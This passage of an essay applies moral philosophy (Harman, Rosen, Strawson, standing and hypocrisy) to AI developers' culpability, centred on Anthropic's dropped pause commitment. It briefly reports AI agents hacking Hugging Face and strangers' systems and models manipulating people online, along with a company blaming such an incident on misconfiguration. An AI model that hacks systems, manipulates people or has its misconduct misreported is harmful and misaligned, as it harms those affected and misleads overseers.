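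Governments had heard that Anthropic was adopting the pause unilaterally, so the company should tell them just as directly that it no longer is. Anthropic also said in 2024 that if it ever lowered its safeguards because of a rival, it would acknowledge the overall danger and invest significantly in making the case for regulation. It presumably owes at least that much after dropping the pause before any rival forced it to. Williams and Freund, writing soon after the change, thought Anthropic was doing less than its own argument required, since a company that blames a collective action problem ought to be pressing hard for rules that would solve it. In November 2026 Dario Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that proposes principles for AI legislation and describes voluntary steps Anthropic has taken towards them. This is the right kind of effort, whether or not it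 is enough.

The new documents are also partial compensation. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that by October 2026 the company had finished one of its main roadmap goals, almost three months early. The goal was to build an automated system that finds weaknesses in its safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. This is useful work, and some evidence that the company takes its non-binding goals seriously. But a researcher who joined because they expected Anthropic to stop if necessary did not ask for better testing instead.

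Anthropic then did something close to what the old policy might have required. It held back its next frontier model for six weeks to develop better protections, and Amodei said the delay could be longer if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes the decision as a pause in general release so that safety measures could keep up with development. Mowshowitz had said in April that he would publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at real cost. A six-week delay may or may not meet that condition.

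The delay reduces the loss to those who relied on the old policy, since they are getting part of what they wanted, but it does not restore the promise. Anthropic said in an April 2026 clarification that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit, which means it also remains free not to. Similarly, a friend who cancels her promise to look after your dog and then happens to do so for a weekend has been kind to you, but you still couldn't have counted on her.

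### The broken promise in the matched comparison

Suppose that, of the two developers that released the same model without the same filter, one had promised its staff and customers that it would never do this, and the indifferent one had promised nothing. The first has broken its word to the researcher who took less money to work there, and to the hospital that chose its model because of the promise. The indifferent developer can't have wronged anyone in this way, because it made no promise. This wrong is distinct from deception, because the first developer may have been sincere when it made the promise and may have warned everybody before the release.

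How wrong it is to break the promise depends on what people gave up because they relied on it. The breach is serious if dozens of researchers built their careers around the promise, but slight if the only people who had heard of it never believed it. The developer would be less culpable if it had a good reason, such as a real emergency, or if it gave prompt notice and tried to make up the losses.

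As with deception, the people who died have much the same complaint against both developers, since each owed them a reasonably safe product regardless of any promise. The promise would add to their complaint only if reliance on it had contributed to the deaths, for example because a government trusted it and put off regulating. Ó hÉigeartaigh suspects that Anthropic's commitments had roughly this effect, which Thomas denies.

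## Knowing the danger and not caring about it: which is the worse state of mind

A developer that deceives people about safety, or breaks a promise to them, commits a wrong in addition to releasing a dangerous model. That leaves open how much blame it deserves for the release itself. Many of Anthropic's critics think a company deserves more if it warned the public that the technology might kill people and then built it anyway, because it can't plead ignorance. But such a company is at least troubled by the danger, and perhaps the worst state of mind is to know that people may die and not care. Jacob Coxon's comparison of his two former employers raises this problem. If Anthropic's staff understand what is at stake and OpenAI's staff have not really taken it in, it isn't obvious which of them he has criticized more harshly.

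### What a warning adds

The argument that a warning makes the release worse goes like this:

1. If two agents do the same dangerous thing, the one that understands the danger is more culpable.
2. A developer that warns of a danger understands it.
3. An indifferent developer does not.
4. So the developer that gave the warning is more culpable for the release.

The first premise is hard to deny. *Does Moral Ignorance Exculpate?* (Harman, 2011) gives the example of Anne, who spoons cyanide into Bill's coffee, thinking it is sugar. If her mistake is innocent, she isn't to blame for poisoning him, but someone who knew it was cyanide would be.

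The second premise is true of Anthropic. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, its head of alignment stress-testing (alignment means getting AI systems to do what people intend), put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Ali (2026) reports that he also said the company still had no plan to solve the problem. Dario Amodei has acknowledged that researchers understand only "a tiny fraction" of what happens inside their models, according to *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak* (Olson, 2026).

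Amodei's admission doesn't excuse anything, though it might sound like a plea of ignorance. In another of Harman's examples, Alice thinks her spoon is equally likely to hold sugar or cyanide, and tips the contents into Bob's coffee anyway. She is plainly to blame, even though she doesn't know that it is poison. A developer that releases a model it knows it doesn't understand is in a similar position, though the odds may be different.

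The third premise is the weak one. In the matched comparison, both developers knew that a model without the filter could help someone make a pathogen. If they knew the same things, one developer's warning is no reason to think it understood the danger better. A public warning may help critics show what a developer knew, but a developer that knew and kept quiet has no better excuse.

A defender of the argument could reply that a developer which warns people has accepted a moral standard, and so goes against its own conscience when it releases the model. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) describes a view, held by Neil Levy and Michael Zimmerman, that people incur a particular kind of culpability when they knowingly defy what they take morality to require. But a developer can accept a standard without announcing it. The silent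 developer that wanted the filter and gave way to fear of a rival went against its conscience just as much as the one that had given speeches. So if there is extra blame here, it is for acting against one's conscience, whether or not the developer ever professed safety.

### What indifference adds

The case for thinking indifference worse begins with *Freedom and Resentment*, where Strawson (1963) points out how much we mind about other people's attitudes towards us, apart from what they do to us. If someone treads on my hand by accident while trying to help me, it may hurt as much as if they had done it in contemptuous disregard of my existence, but I will resent the accident much less, if at all. On Strawson's view, resentment is a reaction to the quality of the other person's will, and it rests on a demand that people show one another a reasonable degree of goodwill.

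This also explains how excuses work. Someone who says "He didn't know" or "It was the only way" accepts that my hand hurts, but claims that the person could have injured me and still had the regard for me that I was entitled to. A developer that left out the filter because it honestly believed the model was harmless could offer the first excuse, and one that faced a real emergency could offer the second. A developer that knew about the danger and didn't care can offer neither, because its indifference is what the victims' families would resent.

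Nomy Arpaly defines blameworthiness in a similar way. As Harman presents her view, an action is blameworthy if it results from caring inadequately about what is morally significant. A person must care about the morally significant things themselves, such as whether strangers suffer, and not just about being moral. An engineer who can't bear the thought of an epidemic cares in the required way even if she never thinks about ethics, while an executive who badly wants to be ethical but is unmoved by the prospect of deaths does not.

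Someone who accepts this can conclude that the indifferent developer is worse only if the other developer cared more in a way that bears on what it did. One can doubt that it did, because both developers shipped the model and concern that changes nothing seems worth very little. But suppose the filter would have delayed the launch by three weeks. The caring developer would have accepted a one-week delay, and would have accepted three if no rival had been about to launch. The indifferent developer wouldn't have added the filter even if it had taken an afternoon. The two then gave different weight to people's lives when they made the same decision. If the caring developer would have refused a delay of more than an hour, however, its concern was mostly a feeling and deserves little credit.

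Strawson's essay also contains a possible excuse for the indifferent developer. He thinks that we stop resenting people who are wholly incapable of moral feeling and take what he calls the objective attitude, treating them as something to be managed. Some people already see companies this way, as machines for making money that governments should restrain and that it is silly to be angry with. On this view, a sufficiently callous developer would not be blameworthy at all. I think this excuse applies to very few developers. A company whose staff can follow an argument about safety and change a release date because of it is capable of responding to moral reasons, even when it ignores them.

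### Acting against one's own judgement

Other philosophers base blame mainly on what a person knows, and they are much more lenient towards the indifferent. Gideon Rosen (1999), in *Responsibility and Moral Ignorance*, compares moral ignorance to ignorance of fact. A walker who trespasses because he missed a well-marked boundary is to blame only if he looked less carefully than an ordinarily prudent person would. Rosen thinks the same is true of someone who doesn't realise that what he is doing is wrong.

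In later work Rosen developed this into a much more general argument, and Zimmerman has a version of it too:

1. Anyone who does wrong either acts against her own judgement about what she ought to do, or is ignorant that she ought to do something else.
2. If she is ignorant, she is to blame for the action only if she is to blame for her ignorance.
3. People can't choose their beliefs directly, so she is to blame for her ignorance only if she is to blame for something she did earlier, such as failing to ask a question.
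4. The same test applies to the earlier failure.

All blame must trace back to someone knowingly doing what she judged she ought not to do. Hartford (2020) attributes this view to Levy as well. Suppose a product manager skips the biological tests because it doesn't occur to him that they matter, and later releases the model. He is to blame for the release only if he is to blame for skipping the tests, and he is to blame for skipping them only if he knew at the time that he ought to run them, or is at fault for not knowing.

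On this theory, the developer that wanted the filter but gave way is the most clearly guilty. The indifferent developer may be blameless, if it saw nothing wrong with what it did and had not been careless in forming that opinion. This result is strange because it seems to mean that a company could make itself less culpable by hiring people with no scruples.

Rosen's own examples limit the excuse. He thinks a Sumerian lord who kept slaves was probably blameless, because nobody in the ancient Near East had ever argued that slavery was wrong, and it would have taken a moral genius to see it. He says the same of an American father in 1952 who saved for his sons' college fees and not his daughters'. But he adds that the lord's situation would be different if the case against slavery had been "staring him in the face", and he contrasts the lord with Thomas Jefferson. An AI company in 2026 is more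 like Jefferson, because people have long known that it is wrong to risk strangers' lives to save a few weeks.

Harman raises several objections to the argument, some of them from other philosophers. The case of Alice shows that merely lacking knowledge doesn't excuse, so only a firm false belief that the action is permissible could excuse. A company that releases a model while unsure whether it may do so has no such belief. Michelle Moody-Adams's work suggests the objection that people often fail to see that a practice is wrong because they benefit from it and don't want to see. William FitzPatrick describes Mr Potter, a businessman who closes a firm and thinks himself "permissively aggressive" but is in fact ruthless. FitzPatrick argues that Potter can be to blame for forming that opinion arrogantly or lazily, even if he never noticed he was doing so.

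Harman thinks FitzPatrick makes ethics look too easy. She imagines a businessman whose brother calls his methods ruthless. The criticism bothers him, so he talks it over at length with his brother and others. He concludes that economic progress always has casualties and that he is doing his part by serving his shareholders. He is wrong, even though he has thought about it more responsibly than most people do. Rosen's theory implies that he is blameless. Harman thinks he is to blame for both the belief and the action, because we have a duty to believe the moral truths that bear on what we do. She also suggests extending Arpaly's idea from actions to beliefs, so that the businessman's belief would itself be a way of caring too little about the people he hurts.

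The obvious objection to Harman is that she blames people for beliefs they formed as well as anyone could ask. She replies that such beliefs are usually not justified, since falling for a seductive bad argument doesn't give someone good reason to believe its conclusion. If some of them are justified, she accepts that the believer is still blameworthy and has had bad moral luck. That will seem harsh to anyone who thinks people can be blamed only for what they could have avoided.

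I find Harman more plausible about callousness and Rosen more plausible about the lord. But the choice between them matters less for AI companies than it first appears, because they disagree about someone who has thought hard and honestly, with no motive to deceive himself, and has still reached the wrong conclusion. A company with billions of dollars at stake is rarely in that position.

### Four mental states in criminal law

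Legislators have had to rank states of mind for practical purposes. The best-known ranking is in the Model Penal Code, a draft criminal code that the American Law Institute published in 1962 and that many US states have borrowed from. It distinguishes four mental states. Applied to causing a death, they are roughly:

- **Purpose**: the person wants to cause the death.
- **Knowledge**: he is aware that his conduct is practically certain to cause it.
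- **Recklessness**: he consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk of it, in a way that departs grossly from how a law-abiding person would behave.
- **Negligence**: he isn't aware of such a risk but should be, and his failure to notice it departs grossly from reasonable care.

Under the Model Penal Code, killing someone purposely or knowingly is murder, killing recklessly is manslaughter, and killing negligently is a lesser crime. But a reckless killing counts as murder if it happens in circumstances "manifesting extreme indifference to the value of human life". The usual example is a man who fires a gun into an occupied house. He may hope that nobody gets hit, but the drafters thought that taking some risks is as bad as killing knowingly.

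"Knowing the danger" in ordinary speech therefore corresponds to recklessness in the Code, not to knowledge, which requires practical certainty. Even someone who accepts Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 per cent is far from practically certain that people will die. The Code also takes both awareness and indifference into account, since it requires awareness of the risk for recklessness and then treats extreme indifference as a reason to raise the grade of the crime.

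The four developers with the missing filter all knew that the danger existed, so they would come out roughly as follows.

| Developer | Mental state about the deaths | Extreme indifference? |
|---|---|---|
| Professes safety and cares, but gives way | Recklessness, or negligence if it had really convinced itself that the risk was trivial | Probably not |
| Professes safety and does not care | Recklessness | Plausibly |
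| Says nothing and cares, but gives way | Recklessness, or negligence on the same condition | Probably not |
| Says nothing and does not care | Recklessness | Plausibly |

A developer's place in the table depends on whether it was aware of the risk and how much weight it gave to people's lives, not on whether it professed safety.

The last column is less certain than it looks, and the table is useful for ranking attitudes but not for predicting the outcome of any trial. The Code refers to circumstances that manifest indifference, and a jury could infer indifference from the size of the risk and the triviality of the reason for running it. The man who shoots into the house can't defend himself by proving that he felt terrible. So a developer that cared could still fall into the worst category if it risked a pandemic to launch a few days earlier. A prosecutor would also have to show that the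 developer caused deaths that someone else brought about deliberately, which would be difficult.

### Whether a developer can still claim not to know

All this assumes that the indifferent developer knew of the danger. A real one might be merely negligent, having read nothing about AI risk and run no tests.

A few years ago it was easier to believe that a developer did not know about the danger. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, who helped to pioneer the training of AI systems from human feedback, gave three public lectures on it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, summarises him as putting the chance of disaster at 50 per cent if developers press ahead as fast as they can. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team in August, writes in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that hundreds of OpenAI's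 agents had recently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He also says that Anthropic's models had manipulated people on the internet, and that Anthropic had avoided anything as severe partly through luck. A developer could disagree with Christiano, but it is unlikely to have heard of none of this.

A developer might also deliberately avoid finding out about a danger. In *United States v. Jewell* (1976), a man drove a car across the Mexican border with 110 pounds of marijuana in a secret compartment. He had seen the compartment but said he didn't know what was in it. The court held that deliberately avoiding the truth could amount to knowledge. Under a similar rule in the Model Penal Code, a person knows a fact if he is aware of a high probability that it exists, unless he actually believes that it doesn't. A company that skips its biological tests because it expects a bad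 result is behaving much as Jewell did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a related point about blame. If blame required people to be consciously thinking about the wrongness of what they do, they could avoid blame by not thinking about it. Many philosophers therefore allow that believing an act is wrong is enough, even if the person doesn't have that belief consciously in mind.

Developers that profess safety also have a motive for this sort of ignorance, possibly a stronger one. If a company has said it will pause when its tests show a certain danger, it has a reason to prefer tests that don't show it. Holden Karnofsky described feeling that kind of pressure under Anthropic's old policy, though he denies that it led the company to make unreasonable decisions.

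Honest disbelief is different from both ignorance and indifference. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has criticised the industry for years and signed the statement against Anthropic, rejects the idea that AI might kill everyone by 2030. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), he argues that AI already does harm and poses many real risks, and that a constant focus on "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies" has made the situation worse. A developer that agreed with him would have no pause policy for runaway AI, but this wouldn't mean it didn't care whether people lived. Harman's theory excuses moral mistakes that follow from blameless mistakes of fact, and the Code protects people who actually believe there is no danger.

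The excuse covers only the danger the developer disbelieves in. Someone can think that talk of an AI takeover is silly and still be quite sure that a model could help a terrorist with a virus. The excuse also requires nearly full disbelief. A developer that puts the chance of killing everyone at 2 per cent is in Alice's position with better odds, but that is still a terrible chance to take with everyone's life.

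Developers that have dismissed the danger mostly seem not to believe in it. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, told the *Wall Street Journal* in 2024 that worries about AI threatening humanity were nonsense because current systems were much less intelligent than people suppose. Meta still published a safety framework a few months later. Arthur Mensch, who runs the French company Mistral, told the *New York Times* the same year that he didn't believe in artificial general intelligence, and compared talk of it to religion.

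Among well-known companies, Mistral is perhaps the closest to an openly indifferent developer, but it doesn't fit that description well. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, it joined other companies in promising to publish a safety framework by the following February. It missed the deadline, so on paper it is another developer that professed safety and fell short. DeepSeek, which also got a failing grade from the Future of Life Institute, signed a set of voluntary safety commitments with other Chinese companies in December 2024. The third company with a failing grade, xAI, belongs to Elon Musk, who signed an open letter in March 2023 calling for a pause in training the most powerful models and launched xAI a few months later.

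So none of the three companies at the bottom of the index has openly said that it doesn't care, probably because a company gains nothing by saying so. Critics who compare Anthropic unfavourably with an honestly callous rival are therefore comparing it with a company that may not exist. The real alternatives are developers that care less about the danger, say less about it, or are less convinced of it, and we can't tell from a low grade which of these is true.

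### Building what one warns of

*The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of something more specific than knowing about a danger. Its signers object that the company warns that self-improving AI could escape human control, "yet races to build it first". Anthropic's behaviour in 2026 makes the charge easy to understand. *Anthropic's AI safety paradox* (Stan, 2026) recounts that in January Amodei published a 19,000-word essay on the danger to civilisation. Over the next five months, the company weakened its safety pledge, withheld its most powerful model and then released it, called for an industry-wide coordinated slowdown, and filed to sell shares.

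Whether this is hypocrisy depends on which norm Anthropic affirms. Its position is roughly "careful people should build it first, since somebody will", together with "everyone should slow down if they can do it together". A company can build frontier models and comply with both. Building one would directly violate a norm that nobody should build such a system, but Anthropic doesn't affirm that norm. Similarly, a fisherman who campaigns for quotas is not a hypocrite for fishing while there are none, provided he really wants a quota and would obey it. His position gets worse if he buys the biggest boat in the harbour and lobbies for a quota with a loophole.

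The difference between the norms also matters on Rosen's theory. Rosen holds that people are fully to blame only when they act against their own judgement, and a company that sincerely thinks careful people should build first is doing what it judges best. Its leaders would resemble Rosen's imagined Harry Truman, who wrongly orders the bombing of Hiroshima after a scrupulous review. Rosen thinks such a person has done something terrible but is not to blame for it. But "we should be the ones to build it" is also a very profitable belief for the people who hold it, so Moody-Adams's point about motivated ignorance fully applies. Anthropic's sincerity is therefore not enough to clear it of blame, which also depends on whether the company behaves as the belief requires.

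Nate Soares, writing as So8res, thinks a company building superintelligence has a duty to do everything it can to change the circumstances that make building it seem necessary, and he holds Anthropic to that duty. If the only justification for doing something terrible is that you are trapped, you should be trying very hard to escape. The argument doesn't depend on Anthropic being insincere.

Under a comparable rule in the Model Penal Code, people who choose the lesser of two evils have a defence, but not if the crime is one of recklessness and they were reckless in bringing the situation about. The excuse that there was no other way is much weaker from someone who helped to block the alternatives. How far this counts against Anthropic depends on how much the company has intensified the race, and people who know the industry well disagree about that.

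An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose a careless developer working alone would run a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe, and a careful one 10 per cent. If the careful developer joins the race and has an even chance of winning it, the average risk falls to 15 per cent. But if the extra competition makes both of them hurry, and their risks rise to 28 and 14 per cent, the average is 21 per cent, and the careful developer would have done better to stay out. With these numbers, joining helps only if the hurry raises both risks by less than a third. A developer that acts on the second norm needs some reason to think that its joining lowers the overall risk, and should be willing to stop if it doesn't.

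It also needs a lead and a plan to use it. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) infers from the company's behaviour that it means to race to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, then pause and use its lead to make that system safe. CA23 thinks Anthropic has probably improved its competitors' safety practices and that commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy, but on present evidence expects the lead to be less than a month. That is not long to solve a problem that Hubinger says the company has no plan for. The six-week delay that Anthropic announced in 2026 is evidence that it will give up some competitive advantage, though delaying one release is much easier than halting when, under the strategy, everything is at stake.

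Nathan Calvin's nine complaints, which Mowshowitz lists, look different depending on which norm one applies. Four of them concern ordinary competition:

- Anthropic set up a team to design its own chips.
- It signed $500 billion in deals for computing power.
- Its model Claude now "leads" 26 per cent of its AI development tasks.
- It spends heavily on using AI to speed up its own AI research.

Amodei answered that these were normal business and came before his call for the industry to pace itself. That is a fair reply if the norm is that careful people should build first, since they need chips to do that. The spending on faster AI research is harder to defend, because the company is using whatever advantage it has to go faster, which is what it says it fears.

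Two more complaints are about how careful Anthropic is. It dropped its commitment to pause, and it wrote a weaker document for regulators that has no binding rules on how it uses models internally. Amodei said the company needed the flexibility. Perhaps it did, but a developer whose whole case for existing is that it is more careful than the others has less room to trade care for flexibility.

The remaining three bear on Soares's duty. After Claude had hacked into strangers' systems, Anthropic wrote to Congress blaming misconfiguration rather than the model's goals, and later withdrew the claim. It said publicly that "you can't do safety from second place". It also gave Congress its draft bill on AI, which Mowshowitz thought was not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. Amodei accepted that the company could have handled all three better.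 They are more damaging than the chips, because a company that says it is trapped in a race has more reason than anyone not to tell lawmakers that an alarming incident was a configuration error.

Amodei countered with a list of things Anthropic had done over the past year at commercial cost. It backed California's safety law, SB 53, when regulation was unpopular, and argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. It built strict biological safeguards after worrying trial results, and says it has blocked possible attempts to misuse its models for weapons. It delayed its Mythos model, supported controls on chip exports, refused to sell to companies based in China, clashed with the Pentagon, and gave 5 per cent of its stock to a public benefit fund. He thinks these far outweigh what Calvin listed.

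The second norm requires several of these steps. The safeguards and the delay show care, and the support for SB 53 and export controls was an attempt to change the circumstances. The steps also count in Anthropic's favor under Strawson's and Arpaly's theories, because a company that gives up revenue to stop people from making weapons is not indifferent to whether they do. I think Anthropic showed better quality of will than a developer that would have done none of this.

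Amodei judges the company by whether the good outweighs the bad, while Soares judges it by whether it is doing everything it can. Nobody meets Soares's standard if it is taken literally. Amodei's is too lax for someone imposing a risk of death on people who never agreed to it, since a lifeguard can't make up for leaving in the afternoon by having done the job well in the morning. A reasonable standard lies between the two. At a minimum, the company shouldn't make the race harder to stop, and it should tell people plainly how dangerous it thinks its work is.

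Soares thinks it fails at the second of these. In September the American television journalist Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. According to Soares, Amodei turned to the subject of Coxon's resignation and claimed that Coxon's concerns were not mainly about Anthropic, which Coxon denied almost at once. The closest Amodei came to an answer was that the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high". He may have been trying not to cause panic, and his essays are much franker. But any agreement to slow down would need public support, and people are unlikely to give it if the person warning them sounds reassuring when asked.

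## Who has standing to blame: the hypocrite and the critic

Suppose the developer that promised a pathogen filter and then left it out condemns a rival in public for doing the same. The rival replies, "Who are you to talk?" The rival is challenging the developer's standing to blame, meaning its entitlement to complain, without denying that leaving out the filter was wrong.

People can lack standing without being hypocrites. *Subjunctive Hypocrisy* (Isserow 2022) describes a couple quarrelling because one of them has eaten the other's cheesecake. A neighbour who puts his head through the kitchen window to join in may be right about who is at fault, but the quarrel is none of his business. Hypocrites are supposed to lose their standing because of how they treat their own faults. Most philosophers who write about standing agree that hypocrites lose it, but they disagree about why.

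### From equality to the right to blame

Fritz and Miller treat standing as a right and try to show how a hypocrite forfeits it. Applied to Jeff, the test cheat who blames Kate for cheating too, the argument goes like this:

1. Jeff is disposed to blame other people for cheating but not himself, and nothing justifies the difference.
2. He therefore rejects the impartiality of morality where cheating is concerned.
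3. The equality of persons implies that morality is impartial, so in rejecting impartiality he also rejects equality.
4. The equality of persons is what gives him the right to blame Kate.
5. Someone who rejects the basis of a right forfeits the right, unless it is one that nobody can lose.
6. So Jeff has forfeited the right to blame Kate for cheating.

Jeff needn't have thought about any of this, because the rejection can be implicit in how he treats himself. The fourth step rests on the idea that everyone has the right to blame wrongdoers and is open to blame in turn. Fritz and Miller think the best explanation is simply that we are all persons. They support the fifth step with the example of a son who disowns his family and comes back years later to demand his inheritance. He can't appeal to a relationship he has rejected. The comparison is imperfect, since the son knew he was leaving,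 whereas Jeff may not know he has rejected anything.

Jeff still has standing to blame people for theft, and he regains his standing on cheating once he is disposed to blame himself for it as he would anyone else. Fritz and Miller also allow that it can be right to blame someone without having standing if the consequences of keeping quiet would be terrible enough.

In *The Commitment Account of Hypocrisy*, Rossi objects that the first step is false of many hypocrites. Tartuffe only pretends to blame the impious, yet he surely has no more right to scold them than Jeff has to scold Kate. So even if the argument works for Jeff, it explains only some cases. It also oddly implies that the developer that gave way to a launch deadline and hid it would keep its standing to condemn rivals, because it privately blames itself.

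A competing explanation is that hypocrites lack standing because they aren't committed to the norm they are enforcing. This easily explains Tartuffe's case. But Fritz and Miller (2021) point out in *Two Problems of Self-Blame for Accounts of Moral Standing* that it doesn't explain why a lack of commitment should make anyone lose a right. Patrick Todd, who defends a version of the explanation, suggests that this may just be a basic fact about morality. Still, the explanation suits companies better. A company isn't a person among equals, so it is unclear how it could have the right that Jeff forfeits. But we can judge a company's commitment to a norm by what it gives up to comply.

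### Doubts about standing

Macalester Bell doubts that hypocrites lose the right to blame. People also blame each other in mean, petty and arrogant ways, and we don't conclude that the arrogant have no right to blame. Bell adds that we can learn from a corrupt critic as well as from a pure one. Fritz and Miller reply that an arrogant person, unlike a hypocrite, may still hold himself to the standard he applies to others. They also argue that blame can be useful even when it comes from someone who has no right to blame.

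Matt King, another sceptic, thinks hypocrites simply have their priorities wrong, because our own faults are more urgent for us than other people's. Upadhyaya (2023), in *The Good and the Wrong of Hypocritical Blaming*, finds this incomplete. In his main example, Blake has publicly insulted someone's caste and now blames Amy for a racist insult. Blake would neglect his own fault just as badly if he were absorbed in the prejudice of a character on a Netflix show, so King's explanation doesn't account for what is wrong with how he treats Amy.

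Upadhyaya sets standing aside and asks how hypocritical blame can be wrong if it is better than silence, as it often seems to be. In one example, Blake blames Amy for an insult when he has made one too. When Amy mentions his, he admits it but tells her to stop changing the subject. She may still learn something from him. But if he had been willing to discuss both insults, she would probably have been less defensive, and they could have worked out together how to apologise.

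He compares Blake to a man in an example from Shelly Kagan who risks his life to enter a burning building, finds a baby and a caged parrot, and carries out only the parrot. The man acts wrongly because, once inside, he could have saved the baby too with little extra effort. This is so even though he was entitled to stay outside and saving the parrot is better than saving nothing. Similarly, Blake was perhaps free to say nothing, but once he chose to speak, he should have been willing to talk about his own conduct.

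This seems the most convincing account of what is wrong with hypocritical blame, though it depends on the admission not being too burdensome. Upadhyaya accepts that someone who would risk prison by admitting a fault may be justified in keeping quiet about it. A company's lawyers could stretch that exception to cover almost anything. He replies to such worries that wrongdoers usually owe the admission anyway. A developer that left out the filter has to tell its customers, even if it never criticises a rival.

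### A developer that criticises its rivals

Upadhyaya's view suggests that the developer should have told its rival, "We left ours out in March because we were afraid of losing a launch, and this is how our review failed to stop it." Other developers could learn more from that than from a critic who has never had to delay a product. If the developer condemns the rival but refuses to discuss its own release, it does worse than it easily could have, though perhaps still better than if it had said nothing.

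It loses fairly little by refusing. *Hypocrisy in Politics* (O'Brien and Whelan, 2023) mentions Ori Herstein's idea that people may disregard some of the reasons a critic without standing gives them, roughly those of the form "because I asked". So the rival may decide it doesn't owe this developer an apology or an explanation. But it can't disregard the risk that its model might help someone make a pathogen, and it still has to answer to its customers and the government, neither of which left out a filter.

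The developer loses even less when it asks for rules, because arguing for a law isn't blaming anyone. When Anthropic backed California's SB 53, legislators could assess its arguments without deciding whether it had kept its own commitments. A company that has abandoned a pledge under competitive pressure may even be well placed to explain why pledges are not enough. But lawmakers also rely on developers for information they can't check, such as how much delay a safeguard would cause, and a record of saying one thing and doing another is a reason to trust the company less on these points. This loss of credibility doesn't depend on whether hypocrites lose their standing to blame.

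Losing standing doesn't make the developer guiltier of leaving out the filter. Standing concerns what it may say to others afterwards, when its culpability for the release is already settled. In the matched comparison, the developer that never professed safety would get the same retort if it condemned a third company for a missing filter but wouldn't accept blame for its own. A developer that professed safety but never criticised its rivals might have lost a right it wasn't using. If standing depends on commitment, an indifferent developer has none either, since it never cared about the norm. So a loss of standing can't be what makes a hypocritical developer worse than an indifferent one.

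If hypocrites can't rightly blame anyone for breaking a norm, they presumably can't blame themselves either, which makes it hard to see how they could begin to reform and regain their standing. In their later paper, Fritz and Miller reply that a hypocrite first becomes disposed to blame himself, and that this change restores his standing before he does so. For a company, the equivalent might be a settled practice of reporting its own lapses as prominently as its rivals'. Anthropic's published list of the times it failed to follow its own policy is a modest example. Its chief science officer's denial that dropping the pause was any kind of U-turn is evidence against such a practice.

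### Critics who would have done the same

Anthropic can also question whether its critics have standing to blame it. Some of them build AI or have invested in it, and others might well have dropped the commitment to pause if they had run the company. Philosophers call it subjunctive hypocrisy when someone blames another person for what he would have done himself in the same position. In Isserow's example, Sally throws a cigarette end out of a car window. Sam has never littered, but he would do the same in her situation. Several philosophers think this disqualifies him from blaming her as much as if he had littered himself.

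Isserow thinks it doesn't, because the rule would disqualify too many people. She cites Stanley Milgram's experiments, published in 1963, in which ordinary people gave someone what they believed were painful electric shocks because an experimenter told them to. If many of us would do terrible things under enough pressure, and that removes our standing, then we can't blame the Nazis. Isserow finds this kind of conclusion unacceptable, but Adam Piovarchy accepts one about Milgram's subjects, whom he thinks we lack the standing to blame.

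In her view, people lose standing only if they have shown a lack of commitment in some way and are still uncommitted. They needn't have done what they blame someone else for, or anything visible. Suppose Molly and Naomi each decide to humiliate an unpopular boy if he asks them to the school dance. He happens to ask Molly first, and she humiliates him. Naomi has no standing to blame her, because she had formed the same intention. If Naomi had never given it a thought and had never looked down on anyone, she would keep her standing, even if she would have been just as cruel had he asked her.

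Isserow's rule seems the better one for AI. Many decent people might abandon a safety commitment with billions of dollars at stake, and if that weakness disqualified them, hardly anyone could blame a developer for doing it. But the rule is little help to a rival developer that has cut corners itself. Isserow says that a man who makes sexist remarks at work can't blame his boss for passing over a woman for promotion, even if he has never been senior enough to decide promotions. In the same way, a developer that dismissed its own safety tests as a waste of time can't blame Anthropic for weakening a safeguard, even if it never had a safeguard to weaken. Nor can an investor who pressed companies to launch before their tests were finished, though an investor who would probably have done so but never put money into AI still can.

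Standing also depends on which norm the critic is enforcing. The signatory Guillaume Verdon wants AI built as fast as possible, so he can hardly blame a company for racing. He can consistently blame it for misleading people about what it is doing, as long as he has been open about his own aims. Isserow thinks people regain standing when they come to take the norm seriously, so Igor Babuschkin's standing depends on how he now regards his time at xAI.

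Critics also needn't be better than the company they criticise. Isserow imagines Carl, who cares about the environment, and Cara, who cares about it more and gives up more for it. When Cara throws a cigarette end out of a car, Carl can reproach her while admitting that he does less for the environment. He might say that she of all people should know better, which is close to what many of Anthropic's critics seem to mean.

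In any case, showing that a few signatories lacked standing would leave plenty who had it, and the charges would be no less true.

### Being hardest on the nearest developer

Another complaint is that the critics are too selective. Many people who worry about AI seem angrier with Anthropic than with developers they consider more reckless. Some share Anthropic's view of the danger, and a few used to work there.

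Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen calls judging oneself more severely than others "hypercrisy". In his example, Adrian berates himself for stealing $10 from a rich person but only mildly disapproves when Beth steals everything a poor person owns. Lippert-Rasmussen thinks this case is a problem for the equality argument. Adrian treats himself as lower than other people, which denies equality as much as Jeff does by treating himself as higher. But being too hard on himself doesn't take away Adrian's right to criticise Beth. If Adrian can deny equality and keep his standing, then denying equality can't be the reason Jeff loses his. Lippert-Rasmussen concludes that hypocrites lose standing because they don't take the norm seriously.

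Tierney, in *Hypercrisy and Standing to Self-Blame*, replies that this explanation has the same problem. A hypercrite who punishes himself for every white lie but barely minds other people's serious deceptions may be acting from self-loathing, without any concern for honesty. She suggests that hypercrites keep their standing to blame others but lack standing to blame themselves, which is why their friends ask, "Would you treat another person this way?"

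Fritz and Miller accept that Adrian has no standing to blame Beth, and they argue that nothing supports the intuition that he does. Vogt also defends the equality argument against this objection. But it is very hard to believe that Beth may dismiss Adrian's blame because he feels excessive guilt over $10, and this seems a good reason to doubt the argument.

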